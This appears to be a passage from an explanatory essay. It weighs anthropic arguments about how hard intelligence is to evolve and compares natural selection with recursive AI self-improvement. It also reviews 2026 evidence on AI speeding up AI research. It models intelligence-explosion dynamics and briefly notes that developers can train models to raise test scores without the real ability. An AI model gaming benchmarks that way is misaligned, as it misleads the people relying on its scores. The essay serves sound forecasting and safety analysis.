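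Mills and colleagues reply that other animals have precursors of nearly every ability involved, and that several hominins may have approached the human level before *Homo sapiens* displaced them. Neanderthals partly support this. Their brains reached modern size largely after their lineage separated from ours, and no selection effect required this growth, since we would be here without it. But they had already inherited large brains from an ancestor they shared with us, so they don't show how hard it was for apes to evolve brains that large. The change from apes to humans could have included one hard step, but its timing doesn't require one.

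### What convergence proves

Convergent evolution avoids part of the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom note that observers are bound to find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not in octopuses, crows or elephants. We would still exist if no other animal had become clever, so the cleverness of these animals is evidence about how hard cleverness is to evolve.

Suppose that 90 per cent of planets with civilisations have a second lineage as intelligent as crows if that level of intelligence is easy to reach, and 1 per cent do if it is hard. Finding one such lineage on Earth would then favour the easy hypothesis by 90 to 1. Finding several would make the case much stronger if they were independent.

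Octopuses, crows and humans are not fully independent examples of intelligence evolving, because all three inherited nerve cells from the same worm-like ancestor. Separately evolved eyes are not fully independent either, since they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. If that ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to extend, octopuses and crows benefited from the same luck as humans, and counting them separately would count that luck more than once.

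A clever animal may also have a kind of brain that can't easily evolve greater intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to a chess program that beats every human player but can't easily be adapted to anything else. They also describe a possibility that neither convergence nor timing could reveal. The first nervous system to evolve on a planet might fill every niche and keep out later designs. If most planets got stuck with a design that could never support human-level intelligence, the planets where such intelligence did evolve would have the same history as ours, so their inhabitants could not tell from that history how lucky they had been.

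Convergence is therefore good evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system like that ancestor's to a crow's without extraordinary luck. It is not evidence about how hard it was for nerve cells to evolve, or how hard it is to go from crow-level to human-level intelligence, which only one surviving lineage has done.

The first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from doing so, so the lack of a second such lineage does not settle how hard that level is to evolve. Humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user, and other hominins have disappeared.

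### Two ways to reason from your own existence

Carter's argument depends on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, by which your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers.

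Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and then learn that your room is one of the first ten.

Under self-sampling alone, you begin by giving heads and tails equal chances. After heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, whereas after tails the chance was only 1 in 100. Learning your room number therefore raises the probability of heads to

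0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101

With self-indication added, you start by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, so you end up giving heads and tails equal chances.

The same reasoning applies if we replace the rooms with a million habitable planets. If intelligence evolves easily, 100,000 of them produce a civilisation, and if it is hard, only one does. Under self-sampling with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every observer in either case lives on a successful planet, so your existence favours neither. That leaves the evidence from timing and convergence, and with a wide range of possible waiting times, timing suggests that intelligence is rare. Under self-indication, your existence favours the easy case by 100,000 to 1 before you consider the fossil evidence.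 Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that adding this assumption to their model reversed their conclusion.

The self-indication assumption favours intelligence being moderately hard to evolve rather than as easy as possible, or else some obstacle that stops civilisations from spreading after they appear. If intelligence evolved very quickly, few civilisations would appear as late as ours. If it were common and civilisations tended to spread between stars, others might have reached Earth before humans evolved. The assumption still makes odds such as one in 10^1000 almost impossible to believe.

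The usual objection to self-indication is that anyone who gives even a small chance to an infinite universe full of observers like us must become certain of it without any astronomical evidence. Self-sampling has a different problem, which is that its answers depend on the choice of reference class, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. If the class is all humans who will ever live, being among the first 100 billion or so is evidence that there will never be trillions, just as a low room number is evidence of heads. Philosophers have not settled which of these problems is worse. Until they do, two people can accept the same fossil evidence and the same range of possible waiting times and still disagree about whether a planet like Earth usually produces intelligence or almost never does.

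## Natural selection compared with recursive self-improvement in machines

From the 1970s onwards, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that human evolution shows that thinking machines are possible. Birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and he thought brains were the same kind of proof. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a short version of this argument, reasoning that evolution produced human intelligence by purely mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably do it too, before long.

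Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and that engineers can find whatever evolution can find. We cannot infer the first assumption from our own existence. Anyone confident enough to grant the second hardly needs the evolutionary argument, because engineers that good might build intelligent machines even if evolution had been very lucky.

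### The computing needed to repeat evolution

Engineers would not have to be so clever if they could rerun evolution on a computer. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast that computer would have to be. The world contains about 10^19 insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they have 10^24 between them, and Shulman and Bostrom raised this to 10^25 to include other animals. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means simulating these neurons a billion times faster than real time. The crudest neuron models need about one operation per second for each neuron, and the most detailed need about 10^10. The computer would therefore have to perform

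10^25 × 10^9 × 1 = 10^34

operations per second at the low end, and 10^44 at the high end.

Shulman and Bostrom's published range is 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small and should be 10^34. That figure also better fits their conclusion that a century of progress in computing would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so a century of progress at that rate would reach about 10^31.

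Developers of current AI models have used far less computing than this. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Running the evolution computer for a year at 10^34 operations per second would take 3 × 10^41 operations, which is 3 × 10^15 times that limit. Even a model trained with a thousand times as much computing as those Claude models would fall short by a factor of 3 × 10^12.

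Engineers have built machines that solve a wide range of hard problems with far less computation than evolution used. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, describes a model that resolved a series of open questions in mathematics. Natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence. For example, mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Shulman and Bostrom had thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

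The comparison shows that engineers who can start from evolution's results do not need the huge amount of computation that repeating evolution would take. It does not show that intelligence could evolve from scratch with little computation. AI models learn from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved and whose culture supplied the knowledge in the text. The training figure also leaves out failed experiments and earlier models.

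### A model of self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1966 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, which then do the next round of improvement better or faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the term more narrowly, for a system that develops its successor without human help. Under the broader definition, people can still do much of the work, so the process can begin gradually.

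A simple equation shows when such a process speeds up:

dI/dt = kI^p

I is how good AI systems are at AI research, and dI/dt is how fast they are improving. The constant k sets the general pace, and p measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. If I starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, the equation gives these results:

| p | I after t years | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | Thousandfold growth takes |
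|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1 year | 2 years | 999 years |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 61 years |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 0.59 years | 0.41 years | 1.94 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. When p is below 1, the doublings get slower but never stop. When p is above 1, they get faster, and at p = 1.5 the equation reaches infinity after two years. No physical system can do that, so k or p must fall first.

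*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) cites a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. All three figures fit a growth rate proportional to intelligence raised to a power of about 1.8.

The value of p depends on two things that pull in opposite directions. More research speeds up progress, but each advance also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. Let R be the amount of research. Suppose that doubling R multiplies the percentage growth rate of I by 2^λ, and that doubling I divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Then

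dI/dt = kR^λ × I^(1−β)

If a fixed staff of people does all the research, R is constant and p is 1 − β, so progress slows down. If AI does the research and R rises in proportion to I, then

p = 1 + λ − β

and progress accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. Ideas can get harder to find without preventing an explosion, as long as the supply of research grows fast enough to make up for it.

The equation needs a scale for I with meaningful units, but there is no agreed scale of this kind for intelligence. Researchers often use effective compute instead. If a new training method gets the same result as an old one with a tenth of the compute, it multiplies effective compute by ten.

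### How selection and AI research differ

| | Natural selection | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Gene frequencies, starting from random mutations | Training methods, network designs, data and chips, which people or AI systems choose on purpose |
| What counts as success | Surviving offspring | Test scores, accurate predictions, paying customers |
| What holds it back | Food, dangerous births, long childhoods | Chips, electricity, salaries, time for experiments |
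| Does a more intelligent product improve the process? | Hardly at all | Yes, once AI systems contribute to the research |

The last row matters most for the growth equation. A more intelligent hominin did not have more useful mutations than a less intelligent one. Greater intelligence could strengthen selection for intelligence, through competition with clever rivals or through culture, but new gene variants still arose at random. Evolution has occasionally produced traits that help evolution itself, such as sex, which combines useful variants from different lineages. But that improvement did not depend on any organism's intelligence, and it did not lead to a rapid series of further improvements in sexual reproduction.

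Engineers can also keep what a system has learned. A child inherits its parents' genes but has to learn to talk from the beginning, whereas a company can copy a trained model onto thousands of computers in an afternoon. Intermediate versions of a machine also don't have to survive and reproduce. Developers can work on a design for months before it becomes useful, so they can reach designs that natural selection would not reach because the intermediate forms would die out.

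AI research shares one weakness with animal breeding. Tryon bred rats for success in a maze and got rats that were good at that maze but not at every other task. Developers who train a model to score well on a test can likewise raise the score without improving the ability they care about.

AI developers also face an optimum, as in the evolutionary models where intelligence has both benefits and drawbacks. A company will stop enlarging its AI systems when a further improvement costs more than it brings in. But an animal has to find food for its brain every day, whereas a company can buy electricity for as long as its investors agree to pay.

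### Culture as the nearest parallel

Culture is the closest thing in biology to recursive self-improvement, because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge. Writing let people keep records, printing spread them, and mathematics and experiments made it easier to identify wrong ideas. In 10,000 years people went from the first farms to computers, while the average genetic score for schooling rose by well under one standard deviation. Better brains contributed little to this acceleration, which came almost entirely from better tools, better methods and more people.

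World population shows that this kind of feedback can speed up growth for a long time and then stop. More people had more ideas, some of which produced more food, which supported more people. Thorstad notes that a well-known model published in 1960 extrapolated this accelerating growth to an infinite population by 2026. There are now about eight billion people, and demographers expect the number to level off at around eleven billion.

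Thorstad concludes that rapid growth often flattens out, and he is right that nobody should simply extend a curve. But population growth slowed because people who could have fed large families began to choose small ones, not because good ideas about farming ran out. The feedback in AI could also fail for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. The supply of chips might not keep up, or people might decide to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for all the leading laboratories to slow down.

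Culture gave people better tools for thinking but left their brains almost unchanged. By contrast, an AI system that improves training methods changes how well the next system learns and reasons, as well as what it knows. Culture therefore shows that a process can accelerate by improving itself, but not how strong the effect would be if it also improved the brain.

### What human evolution suggests about machines

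The economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues debated these questions at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, and the debate later became a book. Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought the rise of humans was a guide to what AI might do, but they disagreed about what caused that rise.

Yudkowsky later pointed out that hominin brains tripled in volume. Selection should have stopped favouring larger brains sooner if each enlargement had brought much less benefit than the last. A human's achievements also exceed a chimpanzee's by far more than threefold. He concluded that returns to better brains did not fall off sharply, at least up to the human level, and that a machine might also gain a great deal from modest improvements.

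The growth of the hominin brain doesn't prove that more intelligence kept bringing large benefits. In the optimum model, the benefit of intelligence levels off quickly, yet selection still raises intelligence if its disadvantages shrink. Meat, cooking and help with children could have reduced those disadvantages for hominins. Their brains also stopped growing for about 800,000 years, which would be strange if a slightly larger brain had always been beneficial overall. The returns to intelligence may also be very different when measured in scientific discoveries rather than offspring.

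Hanson attributed the human advantage to culture. He thought people took over the world because they could share and accumulate one another's discoveries, and that no individual brain was responsible. He expected AI to develop in a similar way, with many companies borrowing from one another and no single system getting far ahead of the rest.

So far the industry looks more like Hanson's picture. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Microsoft's report that one of its models predicts text about as well as one of OpenAI's recent models. This is weak evidence about what will happen, because companies can stay close while people do most of the research, and then one can pull ahead if it automates the research first.

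Culture cannot fully explain the human advantage either, since chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to hold a conversation. Something about the human brain had to make cumulative culture possible. If both the brain and culture are necessary, the comparison with AI becomes less dramatic. Hominins gained enormously when they became able to absorb other people's knowledge, but language models are trained on that knowledge from the start, so they have already made this gain and cannot repeat it.

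The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that the apparent suddenness of the human advantage is misleading. Selection in chimpanzees did not favour ability in science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. Once selection favoured those abilities in hominins, progress was quick because the easy improvements were still available. AI developers, by contrast, are always looking for changes that make their systems more useful. Christiano therefore expected steady progress, in which a slightly worse AI would come before each impressive one.

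This is a good reason not to infer a sudden leap in AI from the fossil record. But particular abilities can still appear suddenly even when average improvement is steady. OpenAI writes that its measure of how well models predict text did not indicate in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Its models failed at open problems in mathematics for months before a somewhat better one began to solve them.

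François Chollet objected in 2017 that an AI system could not make itself vastly more capable just by improving its own "brain", because its surroundings would limit it. He argued that no brain is intelligent by itself. In his view, what a person can achieve depends on their body, upbringing, tools and society, so a baby with Einstein's genes born 20,000 years ago would not have discovered relativity.

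Chollet's premise is correct, and human history supports it, but his conclusion follows only if the surroundings stay the same. AI research takes place mostly on computers, where a system can write code, run it and measure the result, so it can improve many of its own tools. Chips, however, still have to be manufactured. Chollet's argument is therefore strongest for AI research that depends on factories and long experiments, and weakest for programming.

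### Do ideas become too hard to find?

Thorstad grants that machines might reach the human level but doubts that their improvement would keep accelerating until they were hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. He thinks the claim that it would is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but to fewer than one by the 2000s. From 1971 to 2014, chip makers kept doubling what a chip could do every two years, but only by increasing their research effort 18-fold.

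The chip example supports the opposite conclusion when it goes into the growth equation. Forty-three years contain 21.5 doublings, which make chips about three million times as capable. The 18-fold rise in research amounts to 4.2 doublings. Those 4.2 doublings of research exactly offset the growing difficulty of ideas over 21.5 doublings of the chips, so

β = (4.2 ÷ 21.5) × λ ≈ 0.2λ

If chip research had grown in proportion to chip performance, λ would have exceeded β by a wide margin and progress would have accelerated. Ideas got harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved.

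The calculation shows that Thorstad's conclusion requires research productivity not just to fall, but to fall faster than AI can add to the supply of research. It does not prove that AI research will accelerate. Chip designers could not simply turn better chips into more researchers, and AI training methods may be running out of easy improvements faster than chips did.

Thorstad's better objection concerns bottlenecks. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), an earlier version of the paper, uses an example from economics. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster but the last tenth cannot, the whole can never become more than ten times as fast. Suppose AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at 90 per cent of their work and does nothing for the rest. The work then takes 0.9/12 + 0.1 = 0.175 of the original time, so they are only about 5.7 times as fast overall. Making them infinitely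 fast at the 90 per cent would less than double their overall speed again.

The most likely bottleneck in AI research is computing power for experiments. A researcher with a hundred new ideas has to train models to find out which ones work.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating research at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express, it found that the models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

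*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis treats the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

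People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Self-reports like these deserve little weight. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on in a risk report earlier in the year, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

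Outsiders cannot check much of the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what the researchers found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much.

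Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have increased the supply of research by much more than that. Suppose better methods and more training compute each used to provide half of the progress. If only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because

½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2

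Research on methods needs both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it required four to nine times as much when the acceleration began. She thinks it may now require about ten times as much, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

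That calculation assumes that computing for experiments continued to grow at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this unlikely, since a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has every reason to buy more computing to test them. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Anthropic would need 7.4 times as much labour to triple progress with labour alone, but only three times as much if it also tripled its computing. Tadepalli concludes that AI labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration. His objection is reasonable, but it depends on how much experimental computing Anthropic added. The company would also have had less reason to add it if AI had not made its researchers more productive.

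Another explanation requires almost no contribution from AI to the research. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful answers) to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same improvement about a year later. Epoch AI also links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and the use of more computing power when models answer questions. METR's researchers had evidence that outsiders have not seen, so they may still be right to attribute the later acceleration to AI, but the published scores alone cannot rule out the simpler explanation.

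Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, based on OpenAI's and Google's figures from everyday use inside companies. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than a well-known forecast of rapid self-improvement had predicted. This is a fair warning about benchmarks, because real work is often vague and hard to score, but it applies less to the parts of AI research that have a clear measure of success.

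### The fall in pretraining loss

One such measure is pretraining loss. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its own models on part of its own computer code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely options, and the later model's to a choice between 2.1.

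*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is so large partly because progress had been unusually slow before. The loss hardly changed for almost three years after GPT-4. GPT-4 itself came out within about a year of GPT-3.5, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them. That is at least half the 2026 rate, and it happened long before AI could do much AI research.

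gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for this pattern. OpenAI had trouble enlarging its pretraining runs for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up on computing. OpenAI's own account is similar. It attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in a smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. In a post that calls for limits on self-improving AI, the company had no obvious reason to play down the role of automation. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested, according to thezvi, that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

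Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家 gives Kaplan's comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
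| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable. Loss falling seven times as fast therefore does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Falling loss could also understate improvement. Text is never completely predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and near that floor a small reduction could correspond to a large gain in ability.

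OpenAI thinks AI could start to produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it suddenly did in mathematics. The analogy is useful but incomplete, as the company partly acknowledges. A mathematician can check a proof without building anything, whereas testing a new training method takes time on expensive computers.

### Telling self-improvement from more computing and staff

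A company can make faster progress by hiring more people and buying more chips, but this is not self-improvement, and it ends when the company can no longer afford to expand. AI can also make research faster once without causing it to accelerate further. In the growth equation, an assistant that doubles everyone's speed doubles k. Every stage then takes half as long, but an explosion still requires p to be above 1. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled could reflect a larger k, a larger p or both. nostalgebraist describes progress after the change in late 2025 as roughly a straight line, which looks more like a single increase in speed than a continuing acceleration. However, a year of noisy scores is too little to distinguish the two.

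Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI research would keep accelerating if computing stayed fixed. He divides the feedback into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, that labour increases total research effort even without more computing, and the effort produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than he had believed. The second looks somewhat stronger, because a doubling of speed without a corresponding increase in computing rules out the most severe bottlenecks, although milder ones could still appear later. The third looks only slightly stronger. Overall, he is unsure whether the acceleration would continue.

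His reading of the second stage assumes that experimental computing did not grow faster than before, which Tadepalli disputes. If Tadepalli is right, the Anthropic data are much weaker evidence of what would happen with computing held fixed.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a small example of progress without better hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard equipment. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that each 1 per cent increase in speed took people roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised version. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained between 1 and 1.5 per cent. At the estimated human rate, the same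 money would produce a gain of about 4 per cent.

If the human rate is an average over the whole contest, the comparison favours people, because the easiest improvements had already been made when the AI models started. Both companies have also released better models since. But the method is the right way to separate self-improvement from spending, because it includes the cost of computing as well as labour. Repeating it with each new generation of models would show whether a dollar spent on AI research buys more progress as the AI improves, or whether the growing difficulty of the problem cancels the gain.

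Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if the feedback were too weak to keep it accelerating.
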